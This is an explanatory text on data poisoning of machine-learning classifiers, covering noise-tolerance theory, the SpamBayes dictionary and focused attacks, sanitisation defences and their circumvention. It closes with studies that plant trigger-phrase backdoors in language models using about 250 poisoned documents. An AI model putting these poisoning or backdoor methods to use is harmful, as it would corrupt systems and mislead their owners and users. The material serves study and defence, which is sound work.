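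If the detector accepts all 21 kinds, it misses the attack every time. If it flags all of them, its false-positive rate is 10%. If it picks one kind to flag, it has a 1 in 21 chance of picking the attack. A poison fraction of 0.5% is therefore enough to stop the detector from reliably keeping both its false-positive and false-negative rates below 10%. With labeled examples of both classes, the general limit for that goal is 9.1%.

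The gap grows with the number of kinds of examples the attack could be hidden among. For instance, Kearns and Li consider rules that require certain yes-or-no features to be present or absent. With n features and a target error of ε, a learner with examples of only one class can tolerate a poison fraction of less than ε/(n−1). For 100 features and a target error of 10%, that is about 0.1%.

### Does removal matter to an efficient learner?

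Empirical risk minimisation is often impractical, because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can mean searching through an enormous number of them. Learning theorists call a method efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the number of features and the other relevant quantities. Efficient methods may tolerate much less poison than the limits allow.

Kearns and Li found a general way to make an efficient learner resistant to malicious noise. If the learner needs m clean examples, the modified version can tolerate a poison fraction of roughly log(m)/m, which is about 0.7% for m = 1,000. At that rate, about one in every m batches of m examples contains no poison, so a learner that tries enough batches can expect to get a clean one. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes doing better as quite challenging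 for most interesting classes of rules if the method has to work for every D.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked whether an efficient learner that withstands malicious noise can also withstand nasty noise. For learners that have to work on every distribution, the answer is essentially yes. If an efficient learner achieves an error rate of ε under malicious noise, then another efficient learner achieves about

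ε(1−η) + η

under nasty noise with the same η. For η = 5% and ε = 5.3%, this comes to 10%, which matches the deterministic limits.

The proof treats removing examples as a change of distribution. If an attacker removes a share η of the examples, the remaining examples are a clean sample from a different distribution, D′. The false examples the attacker adds are then ordinary malicious noise on top of D′. Since the learner works for every distribution, its error rate on D′ is at most ε. D′ accounts for a share 1−η of D, and at worst the classifier gets everything in the remaining share η wrong, which gives the formula.

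This part of the proof assumes that the attacker decides what to remove and add before seeing the sample. A nasty attacker decides afterwards, but a 2025 result by Blanc and Valiant shows that this advantage largely disappears if the learner collects a larger sample and trains on a random part of it. So a nasty attacker gains more from being able to remove examples than from seeing the whole sample first.

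Nasty noise does undermine one common way to make a learner more reliable. Developers can split the data into parts, hold one back, train a classifier on each of the others, and keep the classifier that does best on the held-back part. But the attacker sees all the parts together and can coordinate the corruption across them, so the held-back part is no longer an independent test. Blanc and colleagues prove that this procedure can fail and give a more complicated one that works.

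### When the learner relies on a known distribution

The result is very different for learners designed for one particular distribution. Blanc and colleagues show that for any number r, however large, there is a class of rules and a poison fraction η for which an efficient learner can reach high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. With r = 100, for example, a nasty attacker would need less than a hundredth as much poison as a malicious one to make learning fail.

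The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Each rule in the class contains a secret key. The labels of some inputs, the "key side", give an encoded version of the key, with many inputs for each bit. The labels of the other inputs come from a function that looks random to anyone without the key. A learner that recovers the key can label every input correctly, but without it the learner can only guess the labels outside the key side.

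Under malicious noise, the attacker can add an example that contradicts a key bit, but the true example usually remains. The learner then has the same input with both labels, so it can detect the tampering but can't determine the bit's original value. This is an erasure, and the code used to encode the key tolerates many erasures. The learner narrows the key down to a short list of candidates and tests them on the other inputs.

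A nasty attacker can flip a bit without leaving a contradiction by replacing the true example. The encoded keys consist mostly of zeros, so the attacker only has to turn the few ones into zeros. Every key then looks the same, and the learner can't recover the original.

This difference can arise only because the learner can rely on the key-side inputs appearing in the data. A learner that had to work on every distribution would fail, even without an attacker, on one where those inputs never occurred. Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that the class of rules is artificial, and leave open when the gap is large for more natural classes.

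### Learners that ignore contradictions

The learner in that proof uses contradictions as evidence of tampering, which many learners don't do. Blanc and colleagues say a learner ignores contradictory examples if its output stays the same when someone adds two copies of an input to the training data, one with each label. This includes methods that code the labels as +1 and −1 and use only averages of the label times some function of the input, since the two copies cancel out.

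For these learners, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by a factor of about two, even when the distribution is fixed. An efficient learner of this kind that tolerates 5% malicious noise can be turned into an efficient one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 2.5%, with almost the same accuracy.

The factor of two arises because an attacker who can only add examples needs two additions to match one replacement. Suppose a nasty attacker replaces a legitimate invoice with a false example. The add-only attacker can get the same result by adding a copy of the invoice labeled malicious, which cancels the original because the learner ignores the pair, and then adding the false example. So a learner that can withstand a certain number of additions can withstand about half as many replacements.

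Blanc and colleagues also prove that the factor cannot be smaller in general, again assuming one-way functions exist. Cancelling an example may be harder in practice than in theory. A spammer, for instance, would have to obtain an exact copy of someone else's legitimate message and get the filter's owner to label it as spam.

### What the limits mean for a particular dataset

In this theory, "fixed distribution" describes what the learner can rely on, not whether the attacker can change B. A fixed-distribution learner needs to succeed on only one distribution, which its designer knows. In the result about secret keys, for example, that distribution makes every combination of yes-or-no features equally likely. A distribution-independent learner has to succeed whatever D is. In both settings D stays the same, and the attacker corrupts only the training sample. The designer of a real spam filter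 is somewhere between the two settings, since they cannot write down D but know a good deal about ordinary mail.

The limits are also worst cases. Kearns and Li choose the two rules and the distributions of both classes to suit the attacker, including a benign distribution B that gives the input on which the rules disagree exactly the probability the attack needs. A real dataset may not suit the attacker so well. Suppose the only two plausible rules disagree on 20% of inputs, and the attacker controls 50 examples out of 1,000. About 190 of the 950 clean examples fall where the rules disagree, so their true labels outnumber the attacker's 50 false ones by almost four to one. If the rules disagree on only 1% of inputs, the attacker can easily hide which one is true, but this makes the classifier wrong on at most 1% of inputs.

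A classifier can also have a low total error and still miss many attacks when malicious traffic is rare. The original theorem by Kearns and Li is more informative because it requires a low error rate on each class separately. Under that theorem, a defender who wants to guarantee false-positive and false-negative rates below 0.1% has to keep the poison fraction in each class below about 0.1%.

These figures are for the best possible learner, and the methods used in practice can do much worse. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, damaged the filter without removing any legitimate mail or using any false labels.

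## Why are some datasets harder to poison than others?

The limits in the previous section hold for data that suit the attacker as well as possible. On real datasets, the damage from the same amount of poison can vary widely. Adding 3% poison raises the error rate of one common type of classifier by about 32 percentage points on a collection of emails, but by less than 3 points when telling apart some pairs of handwritten digits. Much of the difference seems to come from the clean data and from how unusual a training example can be before the defender removes it.

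### Rare words and the dictionary attack

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes works because most words are rare. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give the formulas behind each word's score. Let s be the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and h the share of ham messages that do. The raw score is

s / (s + h),

so a word that occurs only in spam scores 1 and a word that occurs only in ham scores 0. One or two messages are weak evidence, so SpamBayes averages the raw score with a default value x:

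f = (kx + N × raw score) / (k + N).

Here N is the number of training messages that contain the word, and k sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the default.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, with x = 0.5 and k = 1. The attacker adds 100 messages, all labeled as spam, that contain both words in the table.

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
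|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| gasket | 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The spam score of "meeting" hardly changes because the word appears in a thousand legitimate messages, compared with the attacker's hundred. "Gasket" appears in only five legitimate messages, so the attacker's hundred are enough to turn it from an apparently innocent word into a near-certain sign of spam.

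SpamBayes scores a message using at most 150 of its words. It chooses those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. Poisoned rare words have extreme scores, so SpamBayes is likely to use them. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and by default a message counts as ham up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. For example, a message with fifteen usable words that all score 0.1 gets a combined score of almost 0. If five of those words rise to 0.95, the combined score becomes about 0.33 and the message is marked "unsure".

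Poisoning a handful of rare words achieves little, because any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message. But Huang and colleagues point out that a message is quite likely to contain several rare words. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its popularity rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that followed this law exactly, each word outside the top 10,000 would occur less than once in 120,000 words of text. Together, though, these words would make up about 19% of the text, or 38 words in a 200-word email. An attacker who poisons all of them will therefore affect nearly every message.

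Nelson and colleagues show that poisoning one word leaves the scores of other words unchanged, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Adding words therefore never weakens the attack, and the optimal attack email would contain every possible word. An attacker who knows something about the benign distribution B can shorten the list by leaving out words that legitimate senders never use.

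### How much damage did the dictionary attack do?

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails built around Enron's mail. They added attack emails with empty headers, which made up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet word list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

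Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack on smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison. The table shows the effect on legitimate messages. The last row gives the results for a simulated attacker who can include every word.

| Attack | Delivered as ham | Marked unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
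| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The poison fraction understates the size of these attacks because it measures messages, not words. At 2% poison, the 204 attack emails using the Usenet list contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. A filter that excluded extremely long messages from training would probably have resisted this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer tokens would make the attack harder to detect, but they do not explore how attackers and defenders would compete over detection.

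### Blocking one message

An attacker may want to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In this "focused" attack, the attacker sends spam containing words they expect in the message, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000 and tried to block 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages. The attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target.

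Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter trains on it. The version that Barreno and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. Draw several small training sets from mail that the defender already has, each with a separate "quiz" set of labeled messages.
2. Train one filter on each small training set, and another on the same set plus the new message.
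3. Compare the two filters' accuracy on the quiz messages.
4. Reject the new message if it reduces accuracy much more than ordinary messages do. The cut-off is three standard deviations below the median change.

RONI rejected every dictionary email. Without an attack, it wrongly rejected 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam. The resulting filter recognised slightly less ham (95%, down from 97%) but more spam (87%, up from 80%), perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

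The defence did much worse against focused attacks. It rejected only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The next table shows the share of 35 targets that were still classified as ham with 1% poison.

| Target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
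| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI draws its quiz messages from mail the defender already has. It can detect a dictionary attack because that attack harms legitimate mail in general, including the quiz messages, but it can miss a focused attack, which harms one future message that may resemble nothing in the quiz. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in an unoptimised test, and it might reject messages that would help the filter detect a new kind of spam.

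Another defence leaves the poison in the training set and resets the filter's two thresholds, assuming that the attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike. In a preliminary test by Nelson and colleagues, the filter no longer marked any ham as spam. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even at 1% poison, so users would still have had to sort it.

### Using clean data to decide what to accept

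Data sanitisation is a less demanding defence that removes training examples that look unusual. If each email is a list of ones and zeros recording which words it contains, an email with 90,000 different words is a Euclidean distance of 300 from an empty one, while an email with 200 different words is about 14 away. A limit on distance would therefore remove the dictionary emails. A more careful attacker would stay within the limit, so the defender needs to know how much damage poison within the limit can do.

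Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, answer this for defenders who remove outliers and then train a linear classifier. They study two rules based on the centre of each class, meaning the average of its examples. The sphere rule rejects an example that lies too far from the centre of the class it is labeled with. The slab rule measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres. In symbols, an example x with label y passes both if

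‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y and |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)| ≤ s_y,

where μ_y is the centre of its own class and μ_other the centre of the other. The defender chooses the limits r_y and s_y according to how much clean data they can afford to lose, for example 30%. This resembles a false-positive budget, but for training examples.

The classifier is an SVM, which learns by minimising the hinge loss. This loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the example falls short of that margin. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never below the error rate.

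Let L(θ) be the average loss of a classifier θ on the clean training data, and ε the number of poisoned examples per clean one. Steinhardt and colleagues calculate

U(θ) = L(θ) + ε × (the largest loss of θ on any example that passes the rules).

U(θ) limits the damage that poisoning can do. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the accepted poison together. That total can't exceed θ's total, which is at most U(θ) because no accepted example can give θ a higher loss than the maximum used in U(θ). Losses are never negative, so the trained classifier's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed U(θ) either. This holds for any θ, so the defender looks for the θ with the lowest U(θ) to get the tightest limit.

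For example, suppose a classifier has a clean loss of 0.03, and its loss on any example that passes the rules is at most 2. With ε = 3%, the ceiling is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09, so the error rate is at most 9%. If the loss on an accepted example could reach 10, the ceiling would be 0.33, which only limits the error rate to 33%.

To find a good θ, an algorithm repeatedly picks the accepted example with the largest loss and adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss. The examples it picks also form an attack. If the damage from this attack is close to the ceiling, no other attack can do much better.

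The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that new data resemble the training data and that removing outliers barely changes the clean data. The calculation also needs a clean dataset, so Steinhardt and colleagues intend it to assess a defence in advance.

### Why IMDB is easier to poison than MNIST-1-7

The first tests gave the defender the true class centres, which a real defender would not have. Two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (the digits 1 and 7) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), resisted poisoning well. Even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones (a poison fraction η of 23%), no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error rate above 4%. The guaranteed upper limits on the error rate were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

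IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labeled as positive or negative, was much more vulnerable. Only 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the defender still knew the true centres.

The centres of the two digit classes are far apart compared with the spread of the digits. An example that passes the rules for a 7 must therefore look much like a 7, and the classifier can fit such examples without getting other digits wrong. The IMDB data contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. Clean reviews vary in all these words, so the defender has to accept examples far from the centre to avoid rejecting too many genuine reviews. The irrelevant words therefore give the attacker more room to place poison, but they do not move the two centres further apart or make the classes easier to separate.

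In a second set of tests, the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the error rate rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attacker put nearly all the MNIST-1-7 poison in one place, which moved the estimated centre of one class. This tilted the line along which the slab rule measures distance, so the poison could pass the rule despite lying far outside the region that the clean data would have allowed.

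### Poison that passes as normal

The same three researchers then built stronger attacks. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways to remove outliers, each set to discard 5% of every class:

- The L2 defence is the sphere rule.
- The slab defence is the slab rule.
- The loss defence trains a classifier on all the data and removes the examples it fits worst.
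- The SVD defence finds the directions in which the data vary most and removes examples that these directions describe badly.
- The k-NN defence removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

The last three defences are vulnerable to poison concentrated in a few places. Twenty copies of a strange email are close neighbours of one another, so the k-NN defence accepts them. Twenty copies also contribute more to the training loss than one does, so the classifier fits them more closely. This lowers the loss on each copy, and the loss defence accepts them too.

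Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can concentrate the poison without weakening the attack if the defender trains an SVM or a similar linear classifier and accepts any example in a fixed convex region (one with no dents or holes). If the attacker can produce a classifier by spreading poison around this region, they can produce the same classifier with no more poison by repeating just two examples, one from each class. The proof allows fractional numbers of copies. If the defender deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

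Concentrating the poison does not defeat the L2 and slab defences, because 3% poison can't move the class centres far. The attacker has to search for the most damaging examples that pass both defences. One attack adapts the gradient method described earlier for evasion. It moves the two poisoned points in the direction that most increases the classifier's test loss, keeps them inside the region the defences accept, and retrains the classifier after each step.

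With emails, the attacker also has to round the result to whole word counts. If the search gives a word a count of 0.01, random rounding includes the word in one email out of a hundred. Rounding scatters the poison and can push some of it outside the sphere, so Koh and colleagues repeat each rounded email two or three times and allow for the extra distance during the search.

Koh and colleagues ran each attack against each defence separately and counted only the attack's smallest increase in error across the defences. With 3% poison, their attacks raised the error rate on Enron emails from 3% to as much as 24%, and on IMDB from 12% to 29%. One attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7. A standard earlier attack, adapted to stay within the rules, could not raise the error on Enron above 10%.

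The L2 defence was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker could change the classifier arbitrarily. The slab rule helped most on the image datasets. When Koh and colleagues removed it, the attack raised the MNIST-1-7 error rate to 4% with only 1% poison. The k-NN and SVD defences added almost no protection.

The attackers in these experiments have more power than many real ones because they know the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and they choose the labels of the poison. A spammer who can only get messages labeled as spam could use only the spam half of a two-place attack. On the other hand, the defences are automatic, and a person might notice that a poisoned email was a meaningless list of words, although nobody can read every message in a large training set.

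### Three properties that predict the damage

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for measurable properties that distinguish data like Enron from data like MNIST-1-7. It studies linear classifiers trained without data sanitisation, and attackers who can add examples but not remove any.

A linear classifier's score, the weighted sum w · x, places every input on a single line. Using the weights of a classifier trained on clean data, Suya and colleagues define three quantities:

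- Class separation (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores within a class. It is the square root of the average variance of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is.
- The size of the permitted region (Size) is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any allowed training example could have. For images, each pixel must lie between black and white. A sanitisation rule can shrink the region further.

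For example, suppose benign inputs have an average score of −2 and malicious ones +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and training examples can score anywhere from −10 to 10. Then Sep is 4, SD is 1 and Size is 20. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply all three numbers by ten without changing the classifier's answers. Suya and colleagues therefore compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size, which are 4 and 0.2 here. Datasets with higher ratios should be harder to poison.

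The best possible attack is known exactly for a simplified case with one feature, two equally common classes and bell-curve distributions. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the range is wide enough, this can reverse the classifier, so that it gets most inputs wrong. Otherwise, it moves the boundary between the classes.

Moving the decision boundary by a given amount raises the error rate less when the classes are further apart. If each class has a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are 4 apart, moving the boundary by 0.5 raises the error rate from 2.3% to 3.7%. If the means are 2 apart, the error rate rises from 15.9% to 18.8%, a larger increase because more inputs lie near the boundary.

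For data with many features, Suya and colleagues prove a ceiling on the error rate that closely resembles the one by Steinhardt and colleagues:

clean loss + ε × (the loss at a score that is wrong by Size).

The clean loss is small when the classes are far apart and have little spread, and the other term is small when the permitted region is small. However, the ceiling can be far above the error that known attacks cause. For MNIST-1-7 with 3% poison and hinge loss, the measured ratios imply a ceiling of at least about 29%, while the best attacks produced an error rate of about 4%. So the theorem helps explain why these properties matter, but it does not predict the amount of damage.

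### How well do the predictions hold?

Suya and colleagues ran the best available attacks on seven datasets at a 3% poisoning rate. The table shows the results for an SVM. "Filtered Enron" leaves out the 3% of Enron emails closest to the clean classifier's decision boundary, and "Adult" consists of census records.

| Dataset | Error before attack | Increase (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
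|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST-6-9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios clearly separate the two Enron datasets from the rest. Sep/Size also distinguishes the moderately vulnerable datasets from the resistant ones and puts Dogfish and MNIST-4-9 in the right order, which Sep/SD does not. The same is true of logistic regression, another linear method, where Adult has a lower Sep/SD than Dogfish (4.62 versus 5.03) but its error rate rises by only 2.5 points, compared with 6.8 for Dogfish. Neither ratio explains the small differences among the three most resistant datasets.

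The error rate before the attack is a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to poison. Filtered Enron starts with the lowest error and has the largest increase, while Adult starts with the highest error and resists poisoning well. The ratios in the table use only test examples that the clean classifier gets right, because for Adult, ratios calculated from all the test examples are related to the final error rate but not to the increase.

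Under the worst-case theory of malicious noise, an attacker can also raise the error of the best possible learner by about 3 points, since η/(1−η) is 3% with three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. On Enron, the SVM's error rises by ten times as much. The extra damage comes from using a simple linear classifier on data that do not suit it, so a better learning method might avoid much of that damage.

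Seven datasets are a small sample, especially since three of them are pairs of MNIST digits and two are versions of Enron. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, although they suspect that the properties cause the differences in vulnerability. In a preliminary test on MNIST-1-7, they changed one property gradually while holding the other fixed, and vulnerability changed gradually too.

If the size of the permitted region matters, sanitisation should help by shrinking it. On Enron, the sphere and slab rules together reduced the error rate after an attack from 34.8% to 28.8%, which is still far too high for the filter to be usable. Choosing features that separate the classes better might help more.

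### Why some targets are harder than others

A dataset that resists attacks on overall accuracy may still contain individual inputs that are easy to target. Nelson and colleagues show the effect of the focused attack on three legitimate emails. After the attack, the filter marked one as spam and one as unsure, and still delivered the third. The spam scores of words the attacker had guessed usually rose sharply. The scores of the other words fell slightly, because the attack emails added to the total amount of spam without containing those words. Judging by the scoring formula, messages made up of common words should be the hardest to block, since those words appear in the most clean training emails.

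The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues describe, offers a more general explanation of why some targets are harder to poison than others. Suppose a training set has N examples, and the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that the number of poisoned examples a defender can tolerate for that input is roughly proportional to N/n.

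Inputs that resemble many others in the benign distribution B should be safer from poisoning than unusual ones, because a learner needs fewer examples to classify them correctly. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 emails. If the learner could classify a routine newsletter correctly after seeing 50 emails, the defender could tolerate on the order of 200 poisoned emails. If it needed 5,000 to classify an unusual legal notice, about two poisoned emails might be enough to get the notice misclassified.

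The conjecture covers attackers who can add, remove or alter examples. Suya and colleagues warn that it may overestimate what an attacker who can only add examples can do. It is also hard to apply, because n is usually unknown and difficult to determine.

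## Does adding clean data dilute poison?

A defender who suspects poison in the training data could add clean data to dilute it. This works if the damage depends on the poison fraction η, since 100 poisoned emails are 1% of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a million. If the damage depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, the extra data don't reduce it. They may help the attacker, because a larger collection usually draws on more sources where someone could plant poisoned emails.

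Both can happen in the same classifier. Suppose half of a SpamBayes training set is ham and half is spam, and the attacker adds 100 messages, labeled as spam, that contain the words "gasket" and "zorvex". One legitimate message in a thousand contains "gasket", no genuine spam does, and only the attacker uses "zorvex", a made-up word. With the same settings as before (x = 0.5 and k = 1), the scoring formula from the previous section gives these spam scores:

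| Clean training messages | "gasket" | "zorvex" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.995 |

Adding clean data brings in more legitimate messages about gaskets, which gradually outweigh the attacker's. But no amount of ordinary mail changes the score of "zorvex", because none of it contains the word.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The Lethal Dose Conjecture from the previous section implies that adding clean data can dilute poison, because the tolerable number of poisoned examples, on the order of N/n, grows with the training set size N. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* for attackers who know the clean distribution.

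The most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples, where n depends on the task and the input, not on how much data the defender has collected. If n = 500, the limit on poisoned examples is on the order of 100 in a training set of 50,000 and 1,000 in a set of 500,000, which is 0.2% of the data in both cases. At that rate, a random sample of 500 training examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner can no longer count on a sample of that size being clean.

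Formally, n is the smallest number of clean examples that lets some learner predict the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The attacker succeeds by lowering that probability to the level of random guessing. Replacing an example counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simple tasks. In one, all inputs are equally common and have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. With 1,000 possible inputs, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen a particular one. In a training set of 50,000, that input appears about 50 times, and if an attacker removes those 50 copies, the learner can only guess its label. Wang and colleagues also prove the conjecture for classes that follow bell curves with the same spread. There, an input almost as close to the centre of another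 class as to that of its own is both hard to learn from clean data and easy to poison.

Their more general argument resembles the earlier one about two rules that fit the same data. Suppose the learner must distinguish two possible distributions that label the input differently but differ on only a fraction δ of the data. The learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to do this, and an attacker can disguise one distribution as the other by changing roughly a fraction δ of the training set.

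However, 1/δ is only a minimum. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time takes thousands of tosses, far more than the minimum of 50, yet an attacker still has to reverse about one result in a hundred to produce a tie. For data this noisy, N/n seems too pessimistic about what a defence can tolerate. It is too optimistic for inputs that training already sometimes gets wrong by chance. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that replacing roughly √N examples can be enough to attack these inputs, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of examples the attacker must replace only tenfold.

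The conjecture also covers only one input at a time. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to use the same poison to cause errors on many inputs. Suya and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when different inputs require different poisoned examples.

Ordinary training may tolerate much less poison than the conjecture allows. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, comes close to the limit if the conjecture is true. It divides the training examples among many parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote, so a poisoned example can affect only one classifier's vote.

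Suppose a defender divides 50,000 examples into 100 parts of 500 and trains a classifier on each. For some input, 80 classifiers vote for the right label and 20 for another. The attacker has to change 30 votes even to force a tie, so 29 insertions or removals can't change the result. With 500,000 examples, parts of the same size and the same proportion of votes, the defence would withstand 299 insertions or removals.

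If each classifier needs less data, DPA can split the training set into smaller parts and so get more votes. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the individual classifiers then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the amount of poison that DPA could provably tolerate roughly doubled. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign images, they needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the tolerance more than tripled.

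### Why backdoors are harder to dilute

A backdoor trigger, like the word "zorvex", almost never occurs under the benign distribution B. A backdoor rule follows the true rule except when the trigger is present. Clean data fit both rules equally well, so adding more doesn't help the learner choose between them. Only the poisoned examples distinguish the two rules, and all of them support the backdoor rule.

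The limits on poisoning under malicious and nasty noise don't rule this out, because they concern errors on inputs from the original distribution D. A backdoored classifier can make no errors on D and still fail whenever the attacker supplies the trigger.

The attack can still fail if the learner doesn't pick up the exception from a few examples, or if later training erases it. More clean data does dilute the backdoor under a learning method like DPA, because 250 poisoned examples can affect at most 250 of the voting classifiers, and the defender can use the extra data to train thousands.

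### 250 poisoned documents

The most extensive evidence on whether the fraction or the number of poisoned examples matters comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

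Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model with 250 or 500, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

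This comparison varies model size and clean data together. Larger models learn more from each example, which might hide some dilution. The tests that kept the model fixed avoid this problem, but those that trained from scratch varied the amount of clean data only fourfold.

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data much more in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

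The number of poisoned examples needed grows slightly with dataset size. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. For 80% success, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that many other formulas would behave similarly over this range.

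The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo, so that each training step changed the model less, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In a test on another model, Pythia, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update contains.

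Clean data can also weaken a backdoor if the model trains on it afterwards. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the attack's success to almost zero. Pythia's backdoor faded more slowly under further clean training. Examples that directly oppose the unwanted behaviour can work much faster. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

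### What carries over to classifiers

The reason dilution fails also applies to classifiers. If no clean email or program contains the trigger, adding more clean examples provides no evidence against the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The Llama experiment is also close to a classification task, since the model either refuses a request or complies.

The figure of 250 is much less likely to carry over. Poisoned documents in the main experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, including hundreds of random ones after the trigger, so the model could learn from hundreds of predictions per document. A poisoned training example for a spam filter supplies only one label. A simple classifier, unlike a large neural network, might also be unable to represent the exception the attacker wants.

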